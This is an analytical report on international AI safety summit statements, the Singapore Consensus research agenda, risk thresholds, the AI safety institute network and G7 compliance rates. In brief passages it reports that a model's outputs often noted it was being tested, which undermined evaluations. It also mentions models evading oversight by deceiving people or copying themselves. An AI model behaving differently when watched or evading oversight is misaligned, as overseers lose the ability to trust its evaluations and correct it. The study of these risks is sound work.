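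Neither of the two largest military powers seems to have explained its decision in detail. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, and some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which every government wants responsible limits but none wants to restrict itself while its rivals do not.

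At an earlier meeting in the series, held in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action". Support fell by roughly 40% for the later, more practical text, although the US government had also changed in the meantime.

The A Coruña summit also weakens the theory that Britain simply copies the United States. Britain endorsed a text on military AI that the Americans had refused, even though this is the area where its alliance with Washington matters most.

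### Shenzhen: separate accounts and no joint text

Governments can avoid the question of who signs by not producing a shared text. Trump and Xi did this when they discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In September the White House had announced a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

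After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that their public positions that day were further apart.

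The most specific point came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

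These rules are very different. If a commander approved an air campaign and an AI system then picked each target without further review, the campaign would satisfy the second rule, since a human launched it, but break the first. Negotiators writing one sentence for both countries would have had to choose between "any" and "major", or put both in brackets. Bessent did not have to choose, and Chinese officials did not have to accept or reject either version.

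In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement may still have some value, because two leaders can reach a private understanding that they could not defend in writing at home, and their military staffs may know more about it than the public does. But outsiders cannot say what would count as breaking it.

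Separate accounts can also be clearer than this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They issued no joint document then either, but both governments reported roughly the same point after the meeting. Trump and Xi could do the same for military AI when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Does wider support require weaker wording?

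A host may seem to have to choose between a strong text and a long list of supporters, because each additional government brings its own objections. Negotiators usually respond to an objection by making a promise vaguer or dropping it.

The table offers some support. If "strength" means how firmly and precisely governments promise to act on AI safety, the two texts with the most supporters, from Paris and New Delhi, are clearly the weakest. In Paris the governments commended the earlier summits and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. In New Delhi they mostly took note of voluntary projects.

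The Seoul and Bletchley statements fit less well with the idea that like-minded governments can promise more. At Seoul, 27 ministers from a much more varied group than the ten like-minded leaders set themselves a task with a deadline, while the leaders only listed optional steps. At Bletchley, 28 countries including China "resolved" to act, while the ten leaders at Seoul only "intended" to.

These five texts can prove little about whether stronger texts have fewer supporters. One possible ranking, from strongest to weakest, is Seoul ministers, Bletchley, Seoul leaders, Paris and New Delhi. In eight of the ten possible pairs, the text with fewer supporters is the stronger one, as the claim predicts. But if strength and support were unrelated, a match at least this good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The ranking is also a matter of judgement. Someone who valued the leaders' list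 of steps above the ministers' deadline could rank the leaders' text first, which would make the pattern perfect.

Nor are the five texts independent tests. Each host started from the previous text, and many of the same governments took part. Several other things changed along with the number of supporters:

- **The guest list.** The Seoul leaders' texts have few supporters mainly because few leaders were at the meeting.
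- **The subject.** CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate French move from safety towards adopting AI. A summit about adoption will produce weak promises on safety however many countries attend.
- **The governments.** Britain had an election between Seoul and Paris, and so did the United States.
- **The host's effort.** India kept its list open and looked for more names after the wording was final, so its last few supporters cannot have weakened the text.

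The Paris statement is the strongest evidence that weak wording alone does not secure a government's support. Its safety language was weak, yet two countries that had endorsed stronger language at Bletchley and in Seoul did not sign it. Wide support seems to require a text with nothing in it that an important government finds intolerable. That often means vague wording, but it can also mean leaving out a whole subject.

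Some international agreements combine strong terms with wide support. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its 193 parties to destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors. It took well over a decade to negotiate, and it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. An AI summit host has a few months and nothing comparable to offer or withhold. The trade-off between strong terms and wide support at these summits may therefore come less from the number of governments than from the speed of the process and how little a country loses by refusing.

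### Declining to join a scientists' agenda

When a government refuses to sign a summit statement, people notice. Reporters know which countries attended, and they can compare the host's list of signatories with earlier ones and ask a spokesperson to explain. The refusal is also official policy for the whole state until somebody changes it.

A scientist who turns down the Singapore Consensus is harder to identify than a government that refuses to sign a summit statement. The contributor lists show who took part but not who was invited, so a missing researcher may have disagreed with the project, been too busy or not been invited. Even a public refusal would commit nobody else. If a Google DeepMind employee declined because the draft gave too much space to loss of control, a colleague could still contribute.

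For the same reason, the lists do not show national positions. The absence of US federal employees does not mean that the US government rejected the Singapore Consensus, since nobody asked governments to endorse it. Agency staff may have been told not to take part, or the organisers may not have invited them.

Refusal also gives a scientist little bargaining power. The organisers of a research agenda would be sorry to lose a famous computer scientist, but they could publish the same text with 99 contributors instead of 100. A scientist also has less need to refuse than a government does. Someone who dislikes one entry can contribute to the rest and criticise that entry in a separate paper.

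## Which kind of text says more about what to research?

Research agendas are far more specific than summit statements about which problems scientists should study and how. But an agenda assigns no work to anyone, whereas in one summit statement governments gave themselves the research task of identifying risk thresholds for advanced AI by a target date. The scientists who met in Singapore also wrote about thresholds, so readers can compare the two kinds of text on this subject.

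Some industries already have thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, US aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no agreed equivalent. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four kinds of threshold that it might have:

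- A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, as in the aviation rule.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do and on which precautions would then be adequate.
- A red line is a capability that nobody should accept, whatever the precautions.
- A training compute threshold depends on how much computing power the developer used to train the model.

These definitions are not universal, and governments and scientists often use "risk threshold" loosely for any of the first three.

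### One subject in six texts

Someone who wanted to work on thresholds would need a problem to solve and a method. To get the work done, they would also need a responsible body, a deadline and money. The table shows how much of this each text provides.

| Text | Problem | Method | Responsible body | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Partly: dangerous capabilities are hard to predict, but no mention of thresholds | Evaluation metrics and safety tests, in general terms | None | None | None |
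| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes: when risk becomes severe, and which capabilities could make it so | Partly: a list of factors to consider | All the governments jointly, with no agency in charge | A hoped-for date, before the Paris summit | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | None | None | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Yes: how to define thresholds and measure whether a system has reached them | Yes, several | None | None | A call for more investment, with no sum |
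| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No | No | None | None | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Yes, for particular dangers | Yes, several | None | None, though some work may be "critical" within months | A call for more investment, with no sum |

At Bletchley, governments worried about many of the risks that thresholds are meant to catch. In the UK government copy of the declaration, they called for safety-testing tools but didn't specify how bad a test result would have to be before anyone acted. They also left each country free to classify risks for itself, which would tend to produce different thresholds in different countries.

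The ministers in Seoul went much further, describing in the AI Seoul Summit statement two model capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission. The ministers also list what an assessment might take into account, including a model's safeguards, how well these withstand attack, where people use the model and how many it reaches. Neither Singapore edition has a comparable list of factors for setting a threshold, so on this point the politicians were more specific than the scientists.

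The later summit statements contain almost nothing on the subject. The closest passage in the New Delhi text, which Bhavsar reprints, describes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice. A benchmark from the platform could help measure a dangerous capability, but the governments did not discuss what score should worry them.

### What happened to the Seoul pledge

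In their plan of 22 May 2024, the ministers said they would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without precautions. They would also define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away.

The UK government press release made the plan sound firmer. It announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they would "collaborate to set thresholds". The ministers had written only that they planned to "identify" thresholds, and had not called them shared. The press release also says that China took part in that day's discussions in person, although China did not endorse the statement.

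The ministers put nobody in charge of drafting the thresholds. They gave their AI safety institutes other jobs, such as sharing evaluation data and helping to write testing guidelines. They set no date for a first draft and named no government to collect ideas. The proposals were also meant for a summit with a different host, France, which had its own plans for the agenda.

Most of the visible work over the next few months came from the OECD. In its *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD asked, among other things, whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what requirements a system should face once it exceeded a threshold. The public had until 10 September 2024 to reply. Schuett and colleagues, three of whom worked at the OECD, also invited 379 experts to take a survey. The 166 who took part said how far they agreed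 with 98 statements. The researchers presented preliminary results at a November 2024 meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI futures, according to the OECD's summary of the meeting (2025).

The survey suggests that governments would have struggled to agree on proposals even if they had tried harder. Respondents generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold, and that governments should be able to enforce it. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. But they disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many levels there should be. They also disagreed about the role of computing power, although most agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a system is too dangerous.

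Some respondents doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The survey included no direct question about this, so it is hard to know how common the view was. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

The subject came up in Paris only at a side event. On 7 February 2025, three days before the main meeting, the OECD and the UK's AI safety institute (now the AI Security Institute) held a two-hour session at a university campus outside the city. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the ministers' ambition from Seoul. The nine panellists included one person from the UK institute, one from the EU's AI Office, employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, and specialists in nuclear and aviation safety.

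The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by this point, but the session produced questions instead. Some participants said it would be hard to copy the aviation rule because frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has caused few recorded accidents from which to calculate a probability. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it. Afterwards, the organisers still wanted to know how to measure each type of threshold, how to build agreement and what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. In their account on the OECD website, they wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process".

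Governments did not mention thresholds in the Paris statement. In the Council of the EU text, they "note the voluntary commitments" launched at the first two summits, which probably refers to promises by companies. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticizes the summit for ignoring Seoul's promises entirely. This is true of the statement but a little unfair to the week, since the session on thresholds was an official side event. Still, a panel discussion was a poor substitute for having governments consider proposals, as the ministers had wanted.

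The Seoul governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal since. Schuett and colleagues published their full survey results in August 2025, six months after the summit, and did not recommend particular thresholds. The EU has come closest to an official proposal, since thresholds are central to its AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. But these are the rules of one participant, and the EU had agreed on the Act before the ministers met in Seoul. The EU could have offered its approach as a starting point for a common proposal, but the other governments had no duty to accept it.

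Companies did better with a similar deadline. The day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. According to the UK government, each framework would describe when a risk became intolerable, and the company would not release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A civil society group later found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The summit itself gave the companies little encouragement. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the programme left out any follow-up on these promises.

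The companies had an easier task because each could choose its own thresholds without persuading anyone else. But because each was also responsible for its own thresholds, outsiders could count the companies that had set them. The ministers had made their promise jointly, so no single government was at fault when nothing appeared.

### What the Singapore texts add

The 2025 Singapore Consensus makes it clearer why thresholds are difficult. Tegmark and colleagues list "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as a research task, and they connect it to metrology, the science of measurement. A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system has reached it. They point out three common weaknesses in tests of AI systems:

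- A test may measure how good a model is at taking tests, and not the ability itself.
- The results may not carry over to real use.
- The test may fail to capture an abstract quality such as deceptiveness.

They add that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. In an invented example, 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI, and a regulator wants to act once a model raises this to 15%. If the test can understate the true figure by up to 8 percentage points, the regulator has to act on a result of 7%, which is barely above the rate without AI. If researchers cut the possible error to 2 points, the regulator could wait for a result of 13%. A developer with a fairly harmless model would then be much less likely to face restrictions.

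The methods in the 2025 edition are specific enough for a research team to start work. One is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. For harms that have not happened yet, Tegmark and colleagues suggest techniques from fields such as nuclear safety, including diagrams that trace how one failure could lead to another and structured ways of combining expert judgements. They also warn against relying on insurers' methods alone. Those methods work well for losses easy to express in money but can miss risks that arise when several problems interact.

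The 2026 edition ties thresholds to particular dangers. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons. They call for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For loss of control, they want red lines clear enough to apply in practice. They also want outside authorities to know more about the models companies use internally, once these meet regulators' thresholds.

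The newer edition also gives more reasons to distrust the tests behind a threshold. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, could not treat its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of good behaviour because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Casper and Mindermann also mention that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when a model crossed one of the thresholds in them, a problem that better tests would not solve.

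The second edition no longer has the first edition's separate section on metrology, but it still covers many of the weaknesses of current tests.

The most useful addition for officials is the note that sorts the priorities into seven policy areas. Each entry explains what is at stake and lists research directions, with references to the relevant sections of the main report. Under biological and chemical security, for instance, the line on uplift studies and thresholds refers to sections 1.1 and 1.3. A biosecurity official can therefore read one paragraph and go straight to the technical detail. Agreed risk thresholds also come first in a list of needs shared by all seven areas.

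The Singapore Consensus opens by saying that it is not a policy document. This is accurate for thresholds, because it leaves the acceptable level of risk to others, but less accurate for child safety. It says the science there is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. A minister who took this seriously would probably spend less on new research and more on getting companies to use existing tools, which is a policy choice.

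Neither edition names anyone to do the work. The 2026 edition warns that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, but nobody has accepted that as a deadline. It reports that revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year and calls for more public and private investment in safety research, but does not say how much.

The texts would have been more useful in a different order. In Seoul, ministers had a target date but very little method. The scientists' methods came too late, because their first meeting in Singapore took place about ten weeks after the Paris summit, when the date had passed. If the ministers had asked a similar group to prepare options in the summer of 2024, they might have had something to consider in Paris. They would still have needed to decide how much risk to accept, and the disagreements in the OECD survey suggest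 this would have been hard.

### Does a long list set any priorities?

A sceptic might say that the Singapore Consensus is too broad to serve as a list of priorities for funders, because almost any proposal for technical safety research would fit somewhere in it.

This criticism is largely right about the 2025 edition. Tegmark and colleagues arrange the topics by kind of work, not importance. They do stress some topics, calling forecasting the effects of AI on society "one of the most central goals" of risk assessment and the measurement of risk "an important open area". They also mark thresholds as an area of mutual interest, but they never say that one topic should wait for another.

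The scientists come closest to setting a priority when they discuss "model organisms", simplified AI systems that researchers build with a known flaw to see whether safety methods can find it. Citing a survey, they describe this field as important but underrepresented, which is useful for a funder to know. The 2026 edition has no separate section on model organisms and does not explain whether the field has caught up or the scientists have changed their minds.

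The 2026 edition is more selective in other ways. Its executive summary names three groups of priorities as critical after the past year's events: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) safer, and testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight. The policy note is broader but refers to only 16 of the main report's 21 sections, counting the smallest numbered divisions. It probably should have referred to a 17th, since it calls for ways to identify AI agents but gives the wrong section number.

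The four remaining sections cover truthfulness and honesty, trustworthy interaction between several agents, mathematical guarantees of safety, and understanding how models work internally. The writers describe the note's contents as the research that experts judge most urgent, so these four seem to be less urgent. This gives a rough ranking, but the writers do not explain how the experts judged urgency, and a researcher who studies how models work internally would probably want to know.

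The note does not rank the items within each policy area. Under biological and chemical security, it recommends uplift studies with thresholds, shared filters for training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A funder who could afford only one of these would get no guidance from the note on which to choose.

The contributors may have agreed on what belongs in the list but not on what should come first. That would explain why the writers report a high level of agreement on priorities in the conclusion, but also say that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives. In that case, "priorities" in the title means roughly "things worth doing soon".

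A single ranking might not have helped much anyway. A health ministry and a child protection agency have separate budgets, and neither can use a list that puts the other's problem first. Sorting the research by policy area suits them better, and ranking the items within each area would help more. Scores like those in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues could provide that ranking and show a funder how far the contributors disagreed.

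## What did governments do afterwards?

After the Bletchley summit, governments started a recurring scientific report, and after Seoul they formed a network of institutes that still meets. Results from New Delhi are much harder to find. It is also unclear how much of this work resulted from the summit statements, because governments had often begun it, or decided on it, before endorsing them.

A government action counts as a result of a text only if it would not have happened without that text. Dates rule out some claims, since an institute that already existed cannot be the result of a later statement. It also helps to check whether governments that did not endorse a text acted differently from those that did.

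### Bletchley: a scientific report and more summits

The International AI Safety Report owes more to the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, than to the summit's declaration. In the declaration, issued on 1 November 2023, the countries aimed for a shared scientific understanding but did not mention a report. By 2 November, according to the UK government's chair's summary, Britain's technology department had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. The other countries welcomed the initiative and agreed to support it.

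Britain could have commissioned the report without holding a summit, but it would have found it harder to get other countries to nominate advisers, so the summit probably made the report more international. The British trade body techUK lists the report as an output of the New Delhi meeting in its briefing *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit*, although Britain had commissioned it more than two years earlier.

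In the declaration, governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next summits by the time the UK published its summary, so the declaration recorded a plan the hosts had already made. It did not mention a summit in India or Switzerland, whose governments had their own reasons to want one.

The British AI Safety Institute is less clearly a result of Bletchley. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts it among the practical results in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). But Rishi Sunak had announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the declaration, and it grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, the day the declaration came out.

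These dates show that the declaration did not cause either institute to be created, though the summit itself may still have had an effect. Host and guest governments both want something to announce at a summit, so ministers may approve a plan in October that would otherwise have waited until spring. In that case, the date of the meeting would have mattered more than the wording of the declaration.

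### Seoul: connecting institutes that already existed

Four countries already had AI safety institutes when leaders agreed the Seoul Statement of Intent on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists them as Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Britain had given its institute £100 million in initial funding.

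Some of these institutes were already working together before the Seoul summit, according to Courtney Lang of the Atlantic Council. The EU's AI Office and the US institute planned to develop tools together for evaluating AI models, and the US and British institutes had signed a memorandum on a shared approach to testing.

The network itself more plausibly resulted from the Seoul statement, in which leaders expressed a shared ambition to develop one. It first met six months later, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

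Officials credited the Seoul statement. EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a repost of the European Commission's notice, describes the network's launch as building on the statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources used almost the same words after a later meeting in Vancouver. This is weak evidence on its own, because officials like to present new work as fulfilling an old promise.

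The network's members closely match the countries in the Seoul text, which suggests that the statement and the network were connected. Eight of the ten countries in the text joined, and the other two, Germany and Italy, had no separate seat but belong to the EU. Kenya also joined, although it was not one of the ten and had endorsed only the ministers' statement the next day. However, the same ten countries and the EU had already met at Bletchley to discuss safety testing, so the group was older than the Seoul text.

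Without the statement, the institutes would probably have kept signing agreements in pairs and might well have formed a network later. The statement is more likely to have mattered to members without an institute. Australia, for example, did not announce one until November 2025, and the statement gave its officials a reason to attend before then. But a government did not need to endorse the statement to want an institute. India, which was not part of the leaders' text, announced one in January 2025.

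At Bletchley, 28 countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. If the institute network fulfils that promise, it does so only partly, because it includes nine of those countries.

### What the network has produced

The Seoul leaders had listed joint evaluations among their optional steps, and the institutes began them early. Technical staff from Singapore, Britain and the United States led the first joint test, which the network presented in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in method could change the results.

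In a later exercise, institutes tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people still had to check the marking done by AI models.

Two institutes can test the same model correctly and get very different results because their methods differ. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 10%, while an institute that allows ten, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will record about 65%. A minister who saw only the two figures would think that one country had found a much more dangerous system.

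At the launch, governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The pledges came from individual funders and did not give the network a common budget. Governments had committed no money in the Seoul statement, so the pledges went beyond what it required.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to a new focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

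Britain and the US had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes before the network did. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) describes a similar shift in the language of the summits. Dropping the word probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, although no member has given that as the reason for the change.

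The United States stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), its parent agency, wrote that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. By then Joe Biden, who had agreed to the Seoul statement, had left office, and his successor's government had refused to endorse the Paris one. That government evidently stayed because it found the network useful, and it would have had the same reason to stay if Biden had never agreed to the Seoul statement.

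The members next set out some early points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit. In July 2026 they met in Seoul again, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The ten members were the same as at the launch.

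The guide is for outside organisations that test AI models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to:

- define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- make results comparable, both in how testers run a model and in how they score its answers
- adjust a test until it brings out what the model can really do
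- keep logs and find errors

This work is useful and directly addresses the problem in the invented example. It also matches one aim of the Seoul statement, in which leaders said they would try to make their technical methods compatible. But it came 26 months later, and it covers how to run a test, which leaves open the Seoul ministers' question about risk thresholds.

It is unclear how much of the guide is new. The British institute says it builds on existing publications, most notably a NIST document, and NIST wrote in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States might therefore have published much of the same advice alone. The network's main contribution was probably getting the other nine members to accept a common version, which makes test results comparable between countries.

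Individual institutes also published papers on questions the group had left open. Singapore's paper covered testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Canada's argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold material that could help someone cause harm, such as data sets on chemical or biological dangers. France's advised evaluators who are short of time or computing power to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. The members plan to write further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

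### New Delhi: two platforms with little to show yet

The New Delhi Declaration gave governments less to follow up on. DFRLab noted that the declaration contained no specific commitments on shared research agendas or enforceable safety standards. It did mention two new bodies that could support research, the Trusted AI Commons and a network of AI-for-science institutions.

India was planning the Commons before anyone endorsed the declaration. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* reports that researchers in Chennai held an event on an "AI Safety Commons" in December 2025, where the speakers included the chair of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that "Safety" became "Trusted" during the negotiations. This name change is the only effect of the negotiations on the Commons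 that outsiders can trace.

*India AI Summit*, by the Kochi policy research centre CPPR, describes a plan for shared tools, mainly for countries that cannot afford to build their own. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. CPPR counts UNICEF and 22 countries as supporters, including Brazil, France, Japan, Nigeria and Britain. The United States endorsed the declaration but is not among the plan's supporters.

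In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments only "recognize the development" of the Commons. That wording fits a project that had not yet opened. During the summit, the OECD, with Mozilla, the British institute and others, invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026 to help shape the "forthcoming" platform. The Global Partnership on AI also planned to contribute. GPAI (2026), a summary of its ministers' meeting in New Delhi, lists the Commons among the partnership's key projects.

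There is no clear public evidence that the Commons was operating by early December 2026. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official page of summit results, has a framework document for the Commons but no working collection of tools. The OECD promised to feature selected tools in its online catalogue, so some may be available there, but that catalogue did not depend on the declaration. India may be building the platform without publicity.

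Carnegie India calls the framework one of the summit's most significant results and rejects the view that New Delhi abandoned safety. The framework is evidence that India's working group took safety seriously, but it does not yet show that a tester in a poorer country can use the Commons, which is the project's purpose.

Even less is known about the AI-for-science network. India, Canada and Singapore led the group that proposed it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as an online network intended to share good practice, pool resources and help scientists find partners and funding. It concerns the use of AI in scientific research, so it might not improve AI safety even if it succeeded.

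MDDI wrote that the summit had endorsed establishing the network, but governments only took note of it in the declaration. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* lists a meeting in Mumbai in January 2026, before the summit, and nothing later. There appears to be no public record of the network meeting, naming its members or raising money since the summit.

The list of endorsers has continued to grow, from 89 countries in late February to 90 in the copy published by India's foreign ministry.

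Nine months is not long to set up an international platform, and the institute network took six months to hold its first meeting. However, that network connected organisations that already had staff and budgets. The Commons needs someone to maintain the tools, check that they work and help people use them, but the declaration does not oblige any country to pay for this.

### Has anyone used the Singapore Consensus?

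Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) cited the Singapore Consensus in its factsheet for the New Delhi summit, presenting it as the culmination of the 2025 meeting and the basis for a second one. This shows that Singapore values the document, but a host would be expected to promote the results of its own event.

Stronger evidence would be a funding call that quoted the agenda, or an institute that could show it had changed its plans after reading the agenda. It may be too early to find either for the second edition, which came out only in July 2026. Research councils often take longer than the time since then to design a call, invite applications and choose the winners.

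A match between the agenda and later government work would be little evidence that the agenda influenced governments, because the 2025 drafters used documents from the British institute and NIST, among others. If the British institute now funds research on a problem in the agenda, the drafters may have taken the idea from the institute rather than the other way round.

It is also hard to tell whether the Singapore texts influenced the institute network's guide. The guide covers making tests comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities, and the Singapore texts also call for better evaluations. But testers would have run into these problems anyway, and the British institute gave NIST the most prominent credit in its announcement. Still, Singapore's AI safety institute belongs to the network and also published the 2025 agenda, so ideas could easily have passed between the two projects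 without a formal citation.

Scientists might also use the agenda without government involvement. A doctoral student could choose a topic from it, or a company could move two engineers to a problem the agenda lists. The people who wrote it would count that as success, but official records would show little of it.

### How often do governments keep summit promises?

There have been too few AI summits to give a reliable rate of how often governments keep their promises, but researchers have studied other summits for much longer. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked whether the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, keeps its promises. A sister group and RANEPA, a state academy in Moscow, have done the same for every summit of the larger G20 since its first in 2008, according to Rapson and Kirton (2024).

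The analysts choose a set of priority commitments from each summit and look for public evidence of what each member did about them. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance or for action against the commitment. They then average the scores and convert the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

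The latest full compliance results are for the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Leaders made 148 commitments there, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) assessed 20 of them up to 1 June 2026 in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. The average compliance score was +0.61, or 80%. The four previous summits where leaders met in person scored between 90% and 96%. The EU scored highest for Kananaskis at 95% and Japan lowest at 65%. The United States and France both scored 73%.

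Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, and each scored 88%. For a promise to support small companies' use of AI, six of the eight members received +1 and Japan and the United States received 0, an average of +0.75.

Governments kept earlier AI promises even more consistently. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that compliance with G7 promises on AI has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for G7 promises on all subjects. Kirton concludes that governments do what their leaders promised together.

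That average comes from only four of the 57 AI commitments the G7 made between 2018 and 2024. Adding the two from 2025 brings the average to about 91%. The table lists all six commitments.

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | To promote "workforce development and reskilling programs" for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | To "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
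| Cornwall, 2021 | To "aim to rally all partners" around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six commitments on AI governance, standards and related work | 100% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | To "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small companies | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | To adopt AI to help build better energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

A promise to keep exploring ways to advance work on AI is hard to break. The Charlevoix promise scored lowest, and it was about jobs and training in general rather than AI in particular. None of the six promises required a government to test a powerful model, pay for safety research or restrict what a company could release.

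The high average is therefore weak evidence about promises on AI safety, which have become a smaller part of the G7's work. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' AI statement at Kananaskis. The number of promises grew over the same period. Scott writes in *G7 France* that AI accounted for just over 67% of the 70 technology commitments in 2025.

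AI looks less exceptional in a broader sample. *G7 France* puts average compliance with 22 commitments on digital technology, including AI and quantum computing, at 74%, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects.

The G20 has made fewer AI commitments for the compliance researchers to assess. At its November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the US government did not attend, the other members made 195 commitments, of which Kirton counts five on AI.

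### Promising what was already planned

A compliance score measures whether governments did what they promised, but not whether they did it because they had promised. Officials prefer to offer things that their ministers have already approved, since these are easy to clear and unlikely to cause embarrassment later. As a result, a summit statement will contain many promises to do things that governments would have done anyway.

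Suppose ten governments promise to open safety institutes, and eight of them had already set aside the money. A year later, those eight and one other have opened institutes. On the G7 scale, nine scores of +1 and one of −1 average +0.8, or 90%, but the promise can explain at most one of the nine institutes.

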